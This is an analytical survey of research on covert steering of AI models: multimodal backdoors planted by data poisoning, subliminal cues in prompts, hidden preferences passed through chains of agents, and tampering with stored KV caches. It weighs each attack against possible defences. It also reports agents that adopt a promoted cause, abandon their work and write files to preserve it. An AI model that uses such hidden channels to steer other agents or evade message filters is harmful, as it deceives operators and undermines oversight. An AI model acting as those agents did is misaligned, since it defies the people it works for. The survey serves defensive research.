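Each token depends on the ones before it, so if a model draws a picture and then writes about it, the picture's tokens influence the writing.

Their attack, ToBAC (Token by Token Backdoor Attack), exploits this dependence. A trigger in the request, such as an ordinary adjective, makes the model include a logo or symbol in the picture. The altered picture then leads the model to write text promoting the same brand or cause. A user might request a picture of a bus shelter and get one with a company's logo on a poster in the shelter, followed by a caption that recommends the company.

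An attacker can create the backdoor by fine-tuning the model and releasing it, or by planting examples in someone else's training data. In the second method, 1% of the training examples taught the model to connect the trigger with the altered pictures and the altered pictures with the promotional text. Braun and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a Gemini classifier found the target in the picture and the accompanying text contained a chosen keyword. Human ratings of the pictures broadly matched the classifier's results.

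Data poisoning succeeded in 63.1% of attempts on average against the model Janus-Pro. The rate ranged from 20.3% for an invented pear logo to 90.3% for a rainbow flag. Directly fine-tuning another model, Liquid, succeeded in about 55% of attempts on average. Without the trigger, none of these models produced the combined result.

To test whether the picture connected the two halves, the researchers instead trained models to link the trigger directly to the promotional text. For the rainbow flag, joint success through data poisoning fell from 90.3% to 22.7% in Janus-Pro and from 48.4% to 14.8% in Liquid. A poisoned Janus-Pro also wrote the attacker's text for 84% of 300 new pictures containing an anarchy symbol, with no trigger word.

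This is strong evidence of steering across media, but most of the signal is visible. Users can see the logo, though they may not know it will affect the caption. The promotional text also appeared more often than a detectable logo. In one attack on Liquid, for example, the rates were 93.4% and 58.2%. Braun and colleagues suggest that partial traces of the target can be enough to prompt the text. If people could not see those traces, the images would carry a covert signal. However, the trigger word is still in the context when the model writes, so it may account for some of the difference.

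### Training in both directions

The data attack requires the model to learn two associations, one from the trigger to an altered picture and one from that picture to promotional text. Developers can interfere by training on each image-text pair in both directions. The pairs that link the trigger to the altered picture then also teach the model to describe that picture with the original request, which competes with the promotional text. Braun and colleagues tested this on Liquid, choosing the direction at random with equal probability.

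| Target | Joint success, ordinary training | Joint success, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | 48.4% | 0.0% |
| Anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 2.4% |
| Pear logo | 28.3% | 7.8% |

The defence made image quality slightly worse by a standard measure, while accuracy on questions about pictures stayed about the same. It is practical, since some developers already train on all their pairs in both directions. Others use separate datasets for the two tasks, so they would need to find or create pairs with similar pictures.

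Training in both directions breaks the link between the media but may not remove either half of the backdoor, so the trigger could still put a logo in the picture. An attacker might also respond by planting many more examples of one kind than the other, so that the promotional text prevails. An attacker who does the fine-tuning can leave the defence out, so the user has to examine the finished model instead.

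### Whether an outsider could use a channel the model formed itself

Attackers built the channels in the watermark and ToBAC experiments by training models to use them. In the two studies of subliminal learning, ordinary training on a teacher model's answers produced the connection between numbers and pictures without anyone designing a code. Someone who controls the teacher can use that connection to nudge a student model's choices, but only by acting before or during the student's training. The 2017 attack on CycleGAN instead altered only the input to an already trained model.

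None of these four studies shows an outsider steering a multimodal model that way through a hidden channel the model formed by itself. Fooling a vision-language model with an altered photograph would not prove this, since the model may never use its sensitivity to the alteration to carry information.

Unified models are a natural place to look for these signals because they can read their own pictures. Braun and colleagues tested whether a separate classifier could detect earlier conversations in BAGEL's pictures, while in CycleGAN the network that read the signal was trained alongside the one that wrote it. A more direct test would give an unmodified model its own pictures in a new chat and check whether details too faint for people to see affect what it writes. If they do, researchers could try to forge those details in an unrelated picture and see whether the model gives an answer they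 chose.

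## Irrelevant words and numbers that steer agents through their messages

Someone who can only send text to a finished model may still be able to steer it with wording that seems unrelated to the answer. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) did this by combining many small wording choices in one prompt. The prompt in their main example describes a woman's walk in six sentences, then asks whether it is right to cause one harm if it prevents five greater ones. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, answered "no" with 94% probability. When they paraphrased each of the six sentences, for example changing "cool and crisp" morning air to "refreshing and cool", the model answered "yes" with 99.93% probability.

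Agents that work in teams constantly send each other text, so one compromised agent might be able to steer the others in a similar way.

### How small cues add up

The odds of "yes" are its probability divided by the probability of "no". The log-odds, ℓ, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the two answers are equally likely, and adding 1 to ℓ multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

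Boix-Adsera and Tessler treat a prompt as a template with L slots, where sᵢ is the text in slot i. They call each choice of text a cue and approximate the log-odds by adding up a score for each one:

ℓ(s) ≈ β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

Here β₀ is a baseline and βᵢ(sᵢ) is the score of the text in slot i. In this model, a cue's score doesn't depend on the other cues, so an attacker can choose the best text for each slot separately.

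| Version of the six-sentence story | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0% | −2.8 |
| Paraphrased towards "yes" | 99.93% | 7.3 |
| Paraphrased towards "no" | 0.000024% | −15.2 |

The change from "no" to "yes" is a shift of about 10 in log-odds, or about 1.7 per sentence, which multiplies the odds by a little over 5. If every paraphrase had exactly this effect, one paraphrase would raise the probability of "yes" from 6% to about 25%, two would raise it to 64%, and three to about 90%.

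A single paraphrase in this example is therefore not very weak. In a 20-sentence story, each sentence would need to contribute only 0.5 to produce the same total, and one paraphrase of that size would raise the probability from 6% to just under 10%. Many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in an image classifier's score in the same way.

### Twelve settings and sixteen models

Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested four kinds of cue.

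| What varies | Slots | Options per slot |
|---|---|---|
| The animals in a list | 10 | 200 |
| The paraphrase of each sentence in a story | 20 | 10 |
| The typo in each sentence of the story | 20 | 6 |
| The values in a block of technical metadata | 12 | 6 |

They paired each kind with three questions, which makes 12 settings. The questions were whether the model preferred 5 or 7, whether it was conscious, and the moral question above. They ran all 12 settings in non-reasoning mode on 16 models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Phi and OLMo families, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

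A story with 20 sentences and ten paraphrases of each has 10²⁰ possible versions, far too many to test. The additive model needs only 200 scores, which the researchers estimated from 12,000 random versions. Across models and settings, it typically explained about 75% of the variation in log-odds among prompts not used to fit it, and between 54% and 93% in nine cases out of ten. It generally fit metadata best and typos worst.

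Extreme prompts rarely come up by chance, so a good fit on random prompts does not guarantee good predictions for them. The researchers therefore generated prompts that favoured high-scoring or low-scoring cues more and more strongly. The predictions often stayed accurate well outside the range of the random prompts. The researchers then measured the 100 prompts with the highest predictions and the 100 with the lowest, and kept the most extreme from each group. On average, the gap in log-odds between the two was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

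With animal lists, this was enough to change which answer was more likely for most models and questions. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the log-odds can shift a long way without changing that answer, as happened with the paraphrases towards "no".

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also ran a smaller experiment to check how much the additive model leaves out. Each list had ten slots with two possible animals per slot, so they could measure all 1,024 possible lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, the animals' separate effects accounted for 87.3% of the variation, and adding interactions between pairs of animals brought the total to 96.8%. The additive model did worse when the same animal could appear more than once in a list.

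### How irrelevant the cues are

Some of the cues are plausibly connected to the answer. For the moral question, the list that led Qwen2.5-32B to answer "no" contained penguins, red pandas and whales, while the list for "yes" contained wasps, rats and vultures. Dolphins, whales and chimpanzees appeared in the lists that led both Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer that they were conscious. A person might not notice the pattern, but could understand it once someone pointed it out.

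In the metadata, one field could have the value 5, which is hardly irrelevant when the question offers a choice between 5 and 7. To measure how widely an effect was spread, the researchers calculated an effective number of slots:

L_eff = (Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ²

where gᵢ is the contribution of slot i to the gap between the highest and lowest prompts. If all slots contribute equally, L_eff is the number of slots, and if one does all the work, it is 1. In a metadata example, it was only 4.0 out of 12. It was 17.6 out of 20 in an example with paraphrases and 16.9 out of 20 in one with typos.

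Paraphrases and typos are the clearer examples of a covert channel, because nobody would expect a synonym in a story about a walk to affect a moral judgment. These cues also tend to transfer less well to other models. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested each model's extreme prompts on the other 15 models to see whether the prompt meant to raise the log-odds still produced higher log-odds than the prompt meant to lower them. It did for most pairs of models, especially within a family. Transfer was significantly better than chance for animal lists and for some paraphrase and metadata settings, but not for typos.

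Keeping the direction is a weak test, because the second model's answer may barely change. Still, the results suggest that an attacker could prepare some prompts on an open model and use them on another model. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suspect that the cues reflect associations that many models learn from their data. If so, the cues would resemble the fragile but useful image features that Ilyas and colleagues described in 2019.

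### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so an attacker cannot read the log-odds of the answer directly from the prompt. The researchers instead estimated the log-odds by asking thousands of questions with random cues and recording the answers. They then tested each of the best prompts on 100 new answers.

| Model | Cue | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest |
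|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | It is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | It prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos | "Yes" to the moral question | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | It disagrees with the moral claim | 8% | 76% |

These results show that reasoning does not reliably remove the effect. They can't be used to estimate how often an attack would work, because the researchers looked for combinations in which the model was not already close to certain. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is also weaker evidence about irrelevant cues, since its themes included mercy, injury and violence, which are clearly relevant to a question about harm.

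Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers could not mark either as correct. It would be more worrying if the same method could make a model approve a payment or misreport a fact. Boix-Adsera and Tessler raise the possibility that agents could hide cues in messages to each other, but they did not test this.

### Numbers that change a favourite animal

Subliminal prompting, which uses unrelated prompt text to shift a model's answers, began with single numbers. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain number, then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. They found such numbers by telling the model to love an animal and checking which numbers became more likely, even if they remained improbable. The method worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

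Their explanation was token entanglement, the overlap between tokens' output vectors. But the effect can survive when the number is written with different tokens. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues found a number that raised the probability of an animal from 1% to 93%. The same number still raised it to 75% in Roman form, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai.

The connection between numbers and animals is weak on average. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether the numbers that an animal makes more likely also make that animal more likely, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The average correlation was 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in the 70B version, so the connection explains only about 1% of the variation. In two small Qwen3 models, which split a number into several tokens, the correlation was about −0.05. A few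 pairs could still be strongly connected, and an attacker would look for those.

Velmurugan also ran the Llama models on two prompts with different numbers and copied the internal state at the point of answering from one run into the other. On a scale where 1 means the answer fully follows the copied state, copying it at the network's halfway point scored 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. So in the larger model, most of the number's influence on the answer was already present by the halfway point.

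### Passing a preference through six agents

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a number that one agent was told to love could influence agents without that instruction. They connected six copies of Qwen2.5-7B in a chain and told the first to love a particular three-digit number in its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. In a user message, they then told it to get everyone to mention the number with enthusiasm. The other five agents had ordinary instructions. Each agent replied to the message it received and wrote a new one for the next agent.

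To choose the numbers, the researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit combinations on a single agent. For each of ten animals, they kept the ten numbers that most increased its probability, and they picked ten random numbers as a control. They ran 20 conversations with each number, then gave each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked it 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded any conversation that named the target animal, which happened less than 1% of the time.

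When the target was "lion", the chosen numbers made the first agent name it an average of 427 times as often as before, and the last agent 3.1 times as often. These multiples can make the effect seem larger than it was, because the model almost never named a lion to begin with. The strongest number raised the first agent's rate 1,386-fold. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the original rate was at most about 0.07%, which also limits how high the other rates could be.

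| "Lion" as the target | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase, chosen numbers | 427-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Average increase, random numbers | About 21-fold | About 1.5-fold |
| Highest possible average rate, chosen numbers | 31% | 0.22% |
| Highest possible average rate, random numbers | 1.5% | 0.11% |

Choosing the number carefully added at most about one mention of lions per 850 answers from the last agent. The multiples are also imprecise, because a base rate of 0.07% is only about three mentions in 4,000 answers.

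The random numbers are an important control because any enthusiastic conversation about a number can change which animals a model names. For one animal, the strongest number increased the rate at which the last agent named it 437-fold. But no chosen number gave a rate more than 7.2 times the random-number average for the last agent, so random numbers must have raised the same animal's rate at least 60-fold on average.

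The chosen numbers made the first agent name the target animal about five times as often as random numbers did, taking the median across ten animals. By the last agent, the median ratio had fallen to 1.3. The difference was statistically significant for nearly every animal at the first three agents, then for six, five and three animals at the fourth, fifth and sixth. With ten animals tested at each position, chance alone would produce a significant result at about one position in two, so the last agent probably shows a small but real effect for some animals.

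The results were much the same when replies also travelled back along the chain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers reported the probability the model assigned to the target but not how often the target appeared in its answers, because several targets were too rare to appear reliably in 200 answers. The probabilities followed a similar pattern, which is evidence of a change inside the model but not of a practical effect on its answers.

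### The effect on truthfulness

Weckbecker and colleagues also tested whether numbers could make agents less truthful. They used 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This time there were three agents, and they selected the ten numbers that gave a single agent the highest accuracy and the ten that gave the lowest.

| Agent | Average accuracy, "deceitful" numbers | Average accuracy, "truthful" numbers | Difference in points |
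|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 71.8% | 1.0 |
| Second | 73.2% | 73.8% | 0.6 |
| Third | 73.8% | 74.2% | 0.4 |

The differences are statistically significant, but at the third agent the average gap is about three questions out of 684. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral system prompt and 63.4% when told to be evil. Even with the "truthful" numbers, accuracy was several points below the neutral score. Most of the loss seems to come from having any conversation about a number, and the choice of number seems to add little.

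The version of *Thought Virus* listed for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference replaces "viral misalignment" in the title with "spreading subliminal biases", which describes the results better.

### How much an attacker would gain

The attacker in the experiment had a strong position, controlling both the first agent's system prompt and the message that started the conversation, and used both to promote the number. Weckbecker and colleagues suspect that an attacker could start the spread through ordinary messages alone, since the later agents received only such messages, but they left that for future work.

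An attacker who controls one agent's instructions could also tell it to recommend lions openly. This would probably work better, but anyone who read the messages could notice it. The hidden version is useful only if it avoids detection and still has a meaningful effect, and its effect on the last agent was very small. An attacker might do better by steering an agent close to the first one, or by making the first agent repeat the number throughout a longer conversation.

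All six agents ran the same model, which also helped the attacker. The connection between a number and an animal depends on the model, so an agent running a different model could pass on the number without developing the preference. That would weaken the attack but might not stop it, because the next agent could run the original model.

*Thought Virus* says the attack can evade both paraphrasing and message filters. The experiments only partly support this. The agents wrote their own messages, so the words around the number changed from step to step while the number stayed the same. The researchers did not add a paraphrasing tool that might have removed or replaced the number.

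They did not run a message filter either. Their check for the target animal shows that a simple search for "lion" would rarely have caught anything. But the agents were supposed to openly urge each other to mention a number with love and enthusiasm, which would look strange in most workplaces. A filter that flags unexplained requests to pass something on might catch these messages.

### Ideas that spread openly

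*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents spread by openly persuading each other. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one agent's system prompt told it to promote a cause, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers used another language model to refine the prompts over many rounds, keeping those that spread the cause best. They counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file.

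Some models were much more susceptible than others. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model adopted AI supremacy as a cause, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Benign causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents that adopted a cause could abandon their work and write files to preserve it, but they rarely took seriously harmful actions.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, so an idea could survive only in their files. The researchers also tested messages that asked agents to take an action, such as creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency or running an unknown installation script. When an agent had copied the message into a file that was part of its system prompt, the agent converted the next one 55% of the time. When the message was in another file, the rate was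 17%, mostly because the agent never tried to pass the message on.

An idea that converts 55% of contacts can spread exponentially if each agent meets more than about two others. The preference for lions was far weaker and faded at every step. The difference comes partly from exact copying. When agents described an ideology in their own words, it often became milder or changed into a different one. Messages that told agents to copy the full text kept their content over many meetings. Rewording would presumably disrupt a hidden signal made of word choices at least as easily. A number is short enough for agents to copy exactly without being told to.

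A short warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely, even when the researchers refined their messages against it. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message. Agents with work to do also spread ideas less, mainly because the work distracted them. Telling agents that messages came from a social network made them more suspicious. The same method produced no idea that spread through posts on a simulated social network, unless an installation script did the copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

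### Defences for text messages

Few of the possible defences have direct tests against hidden cues. The table gives the closest evidence for each.

| Defence | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in each agent's instructions | Openly spread ideas | Almost no spread |
| Fewer links between agents | Openly spread ideas in a coding team | Much less spread when the first agent could reach only one other |
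| Different models in one system | One model's cues reused on another | The direction often survived |
| Rewording messages | Rewording the text around an animal list | The animals' relative effects survived |
| Averaging answers over several rewordings | None | Not measured |
| Fixed fields instead of free text | Metadata values used as cues | The values could steer models |

A warning works against an openly spread idea because the agent can recognise what it has been warned about. It might also help against an agent that keeps promoting a number. It would probably do little if the wording of a story about a walk favours "yes", since nothing in the story looks like an attempt to persuade anyone or spread an idea.

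Rewording should work better there, but the published experiment did not test this directly. Boix-Adsera and Tessler used Claude to write 15 new versions of the text introducing a list of animals, and left the list unchanged. Each version changed the overall preference between 5 and 7, but the effects of the animals stayed almost the same. An attacker could therefore hide cues in content that a faithful paraphrase has to keep, such as names, quantities or the items on an order.

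When the cue is the wording itself, replacing every sentence with a random paraphrase should remove most of the effect. The attacker's highest and lowest prompts are about ten standard deviations apart, so each might be about five from the average. If a defender chose every paraphrase independently, the result would fall within two standard deviations of the average about 95% of the time. Averaging the log-odds over 16 rewordings would narrow that range to within half a standard deviation. These figures assume that the additive model holds and that the defender's paraphrases are as varied as the ones used to fit it. A real paraphrasing model would favor some wordings, and an attacker could study which ones.

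Light editing protects much less. In the six-sentence example, suppose rewording a sentence returns its effect to the original level. Rewording three of the six would remove about 5 of the 10 units of log-odds, and the model would still answer "yes" about 90% of the time.

Mixing models should help most when a cue depends on the quirks of one model, as the number cues seem to. It should help less against animal lists, whose effects often carry over from one model to another. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that whole groups of models can be susceptible to the same idea when it is spread openly, so a defender would have to choose models tested against the relevant attack instead of relying on variety alone.

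Cutting links between agents limits how many of them an attacker can reach. In the coding team, ideas that had spread well when all the agents could talk to each other often failed when they had to pass through a single intermediary. The researchers had refined those ideas for the fully connected team, so an attacker who prepared for the intermediary might do better.

When fixed fields replace free-text messages, the sender can no longer choose the wording but can still choose the value of each field. The metadata in *Model Hypnosis* had only 12 fields with six options each, but that allows about 2 billion combinations, and choosing among them could reverse some models' answers. To prevent this, the system would also have to remove fields that the receiving agent doesn't need, such as timestamps and tracking codes, before the agent reads the message.

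## Altering a model's stored hidden state

An attacker could influence a model by changing its KV cache, the stored record of earlier text, without changing the transcript.

### Where caches are kept and who could change them

A model serving one user can keep its cache in the machine's memory and delete it after the conversation, but services with many users keep caches longer and share them to avoid repeating work. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, divides each cache into blocks of typically 16 tokens. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, vLLM computes those blocks once and lets every request read the same copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) note in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* that this sharing has been the default since version 0.6.0 and that nothing checks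 whether a shared block has changed.

The software finds each reusable block using a code computed from the block's tokens and all the tokens before them. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that this code does not depend on who sent the text, so one customer's request can reuse blocks that another customer's request produced.

Some services also keep caches in an external store that several servers share. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes how a server can retrieve the wrong state from such a store even when no one is attacking it. For example, during a model update, the store may return a cache made with the old weights because the lookup key does not include the model version.

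An intruder on the server, a supplier of caching software, or whoever runs the external store might therefore be able to alter the cache. Other customers normally can't write to it, although some can influence it indirectly.

### Why some agents pass caches instead of text

When one agent writes to another, the sender has to turn its internal state into words and the receiver has to process those words from the beginning. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes text as a lossy compression of the sender's state. LatentMAS, the system in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), avoids both steps.

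A language model normally uses its final internal vector, h, to choose a token, then looks up that token's input vector to continue. A LatentMAS agent skips the token and feeds h back in as

e = hW

where W is a fixed matrix, computed from the model's own weights, that makes e resemble an ordinary input vector. The agent repeats this for up to 80 steps. It then hands over its whole cache, which covers the question, its instructions and its wordless reasoning. The next agent places this in front of its own cache at every layer:

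K_receiver ← [K_sender ; K_receiver] and V_receiver ← [V_sender ; V_receiver]

Only the last agent writes text. The method needs no extra training, but all the agents must run the same model unless something converts the cache between them.

Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than comparison systems, produced 71–84% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast. The accuracy gains are less consistent than the efficiency gains. On a set of easy science questions, a team of Qwen3-4B agents improved from 96.4% with text to 98.6% with caches, while a Qwen3-8B team fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Both teams produced about 76% fewer tokens with caches than with text.

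The drawback is the size of the handoff. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and each one stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, or about 147 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, compared with a few kilobytes of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists the burden of transferring this data as the main limitation of LatentMAS. At this size, nobody can read the handoff, and an attacker has tens of millions of numbers to change.

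### Replacing part of an answer's history

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tested whether someone who can write to the cache could change the subject of an answer. They asked Qwen3 models for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Separately, they had each model explain the life cycle of a star and saved the cache from that explanation. Partway through the espresso answer, they overwrote the most recent part of the cache with the beginning of the star cache, a method they call History Swapping.

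If the cache covers T tokens and the attacker replaces a share p of them, the number replaced is m = ⌊pT⌋. In each affected layer,

cache[T − m + i] ← star cache[i], for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

The prompt and the text already on the screen do not change.

Ganesh and colleagues used four models, three points in the answer, three values of p (25%, 50% and 75%), three maximum lengths and three choices of layers to overwrite (all of them, the first quarter or the last quarter). The answer clearly shifted towards stars in 64 of the 324 configurations, or about 20%.

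All 64 shifts came from runs in which every layer was overwritten. The design implies 108 such runs, so the rate among them was 59%, compared with zero among the other 216. A likely reason is that each layer reads only its own stored keys and values, so after a partial overwrite, three quarters of the layers still have an espresso history. No run overwrote more than a quarter but fewer than all of the layers, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

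Larger models were not clearly harder to redirect. The rate among full-layer runs was 63% for the largest model (32 billion parameters) and 56% for the smallest (4 billion). Each configuration was run only once, so differences of this size could be chance.

The shifts took three forms. Some answers turned to stars at once and stayed there. Others turned to stars at once but later returned to coffee, sometimes alternating between the two. Still others discussed coffee for a long time before abruptly switching to stars. Some runs never changed topic and collapsed into repetitive or incoherent text.

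An attacker would find it hard to predict which of these would happen. The table shows three runs of Qwen3-8B that differed only in how much of the cache was replaced.

| Share replaced | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 800 more tokens on coffee, then stars, with a conclusion that mentioned both |
| 50% | Repeated text such as "1000" until it reached the length limit |
| 75% | Stars immediately, then a summary table about coffee near the end |

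Models often ended with a coffee table, as in the last run, even after a large overwrite. The attack always left at least the first quarter of the cache unchanged, which held the user's prompt and the start of the answer. Replacing that part too might produce a more lasting shift.

Partial overwrites could still have small effects. When Ganesh and colleagues overwrote the stored state in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers, the model reached item 8 of a numbered list and then went back to item 6. The same overwrite in the first quarter of the layers left the list intact.

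This is steering, since the attacker chose the new subject, but the evidence comes from one pair of topics, coffee and stars. They are so different that a shift is easy to measure and easy for a user to notice. A real attacker would more likely want the answer to recommend a particular coffee machine or give a wrong temperature. An overwrite that can change the topic may not be precise enough for that.

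### Adding a direction that causes mistakes

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang and colleagues added a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. They used a LatentMAS team of four agents, in which a planner, a critic and a refiner prepare a solution and a "judger" writes the final answer.

They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a text attack that gave an agent a false reference answer. They kept the questions that the team got right in the clean run and wrong in the attacked run. For each question i, they compared the hidden state z at the same place in both runs:

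δᵢ = zᵢ(attacked) − zᵢ(clean)

They combined these differences into one steering vector, d, and added it with strength α to new runs that contained no adversarial text:

z ← z + αd

The altered state can be an agent's own activations, or the keys, values, or both in the cache that one agent passes to the next.

The researchers calculated d in three ways. DiffMean averages the differences, and PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which they vary most. RePS trains a direction to make the wrong answers from the attacked runs more likely than the correct ones. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the clean system scored 0.870.

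| Where the direction was added | DiffMean | PCA | RePS (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's activations | 0.903 | 0.693 | 0.292 |
| Critic's activations | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.257 |
| Refiner's activations | 0.912 | 0.873 | 0.195 |
| Handoff from planner to critic | 0.611 | 0.434 | 0.133 |
| Handoff from critic to refiner | 0.885 | 0.487 | 0.027 |
| Handoff from refiner to judger | 0.372 | 0.496 | 0.195 |

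The learned direction reduced accuracy at the handoffs to between 0.027 and 0.195, compared with 0.213 to 0.350 under the original text attacks. The simpler methods did much less damage when applied to agents' own activations than to most handoffs.

These are the strongest results from a search over layers and then over eight strengths, excluding settings that often produced empty or garbled output. Typical results were weaker. Altering both keys and values along PCA directions gave 0.434 at the best setting, but the median was 0.810. An attacker who could not test many settings on a copy of the system would probably do much less damage.

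Accuracy rose above the clean score in five cells of the table, but the rises may not be real. Scores of 0.912 and 0.885 are impossible on the 300 questions in the main set but possible on 113, the size of the separate set that Wang and colleagues reserved for a later test. The clean score of 0.870 is possible on 300 questions but not on 113. The attacked runs may therefore have used an easier set of questions than the clean runs.

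The random-direction controls avoid this problem because they compare one altered run with another. Each random vector had the same size as the extracted one and went into the same place. Accuracy was lower with the extracted directions in 34 of 36 comparisons, averaging 0.779 against 0.906 with the random ones. When both keys and values were altered, the averages were 0.620 against 0.873.

However, random changes were not always harmless. In one setting, three random vectors gave an average of 0.605 with a standard deviation of 0.464, so at least one of them must have done severe damage. Directions built from ordinary runs, including runs with natural mistakes, did far less damage than the attack directions. All of these controls used PCA, so the much stronger learned directions have not been checked in the same way.

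Wang and colleagues then applied the best PCA settings, unadjusted, to the 113 reserved questions, and the handoff attacks kept 92.0% of their effect. The arithmetic suggests that some of the main scores also came from those questions, which would make this test less independent than it looks. A direction built from maths problems also worked on other tasks, which is stronger evidence that the attack generalises. Adding it to the handoff from planner to critic cut accuracy from 0.910 to 0.416 on science questions and from 0.604 to 0.128 on programming tasks.

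### Wrong answers and chosen answers

With History Swapping, the attacker picks a subject and the model often writes about it, whereas the attack by Wang and colleagues mostly produces wrong answers that the attacker did not specify.

Two problems hint that the added direction reproduces the text attack's specific reasoning errors. In one about snails and fish, both made the system misread the problem in the same way and answer 14 instead of 7. In the other, both led the system to assume that a person could eat only whole servings of crisps, so it answered 0 grams instead of 48.

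Across many questions, the resemblance to the text attack was modest. Of the failures that a PCA direction caused at the handoff from planner to critic, 82.6% were on questions that the text attack also made the system get wrong, compared with 66.0% expected by chance. The text attack used 0 as the false reference answer to every maths problem, so counting how often the altered system answered 0 would test steering directly.

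The learned direction at the same handoff reduced accuracy to zero on 500 multiple-choice science questions, where random guessing among four options would score about 25%. This result is harder to interpret because the direction may have pushed the system away from correct options or led it to give answers that were not among the options. The check for valid output could have missed such answers, since it mainly excluded empty and garbled responses.

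A backdoor can produce a chosen answer much more reliably. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) tested one called ThoughtSteer on small models that reason in hidden vectors, much as LatentMAS agents do. The attacker trains the model so that a trigger in the prompt redirects its hidden reasoning to a preset wrong answer. On the tasks used for training, the trigger changed at least 99% of otherwise correct answers to the attacker's answer, while accuracy without the trigger barely fell.

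Parekh tried five defences while the model was running, and none stopped the backdoor without substantially reducing accuracy. A defender with the original model's input vectors could still find the altered vector by comparing the two sets. The largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters. The result shows that hidden reasoning can carry an attacker's chosen answer. Because the attack requires control of training rather than access to the cache, it does not show that someone could insert such an answer into the cache of an untampered model.

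### Whether access to memory makes the attack pointless

An attacker who controls the whole server has little reason to alter the model's memory, because they can replace its final answer instead. Replacing the answer gives exact control, while History Swapping changed the subject in only 59% of its most favourable runs and sometimes produced gibberish.

The objection is weaker when different parties run different parts of a system. A company that operates a cache store may never handle the final answer. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can alter handoffs but not the prompts, the weights, the last agent or the final output. A LatentMAS handoff contains no text to inspect, whereas if the agents communicated in text, anyone who read the messages might notice that the company had rewritten them.

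Such an attacker could probably do more than either study attempted. Zou and colleagues prove that an agent gives the same output whether it receives another agent's cache or processes the underlying input directly. If so, an attacker could run the same model on a hidden instruction and substitute the resulting cache. This should work like prompt injection, except that a text filter would have no instruction to find. History Swapping comes close, but its replacement text was about stars and contained no instructions.

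### Influencing a cache without permission to write to it

Another reply to the objection is that some attackers don't need write access. In *HijackKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that an ordinary customer could contaminate a shared cache by sending normal requests.

The attack depends on how a service reuses its caches. vLLM's standard method reuses a block only if all the text before it also matches. This is safe from the attack, because identical text produces an identical cache. Some newer systems save more work by reusing a passage's cache wherever the passage appears. But the keys and values for a passage also depend on what came before it:

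KV(passage | attacker's text) ≠ KV(passage | victim's text)

An attacker can send text optimised for the attack, followed by a popular passage such as a company's FAQ. The attacker's text affects the hidden state that the service caches for the passage. When another customer's prompt includes the same passage, the service may reuse that cached state, even though the prompt contains nothing malicious.

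Zhang and colleagues chose a wrong answer to each question in advance and counted how often the model gave it. They used three models with about 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, and contaminated 30% of the victim's context. The models gave the chosen answer 75–100% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the caching method. These results are much clearer evidence of steering than a fall in accuracy.

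The figures assume that the attacker has a copy of the target model. When the researchers prepared the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and used it against other models, the rate fell to between 9% and 46%, although most answers still changed. The attacker must also prepare each attack for a particular question about a particular passage, but rewording the question made little difference.

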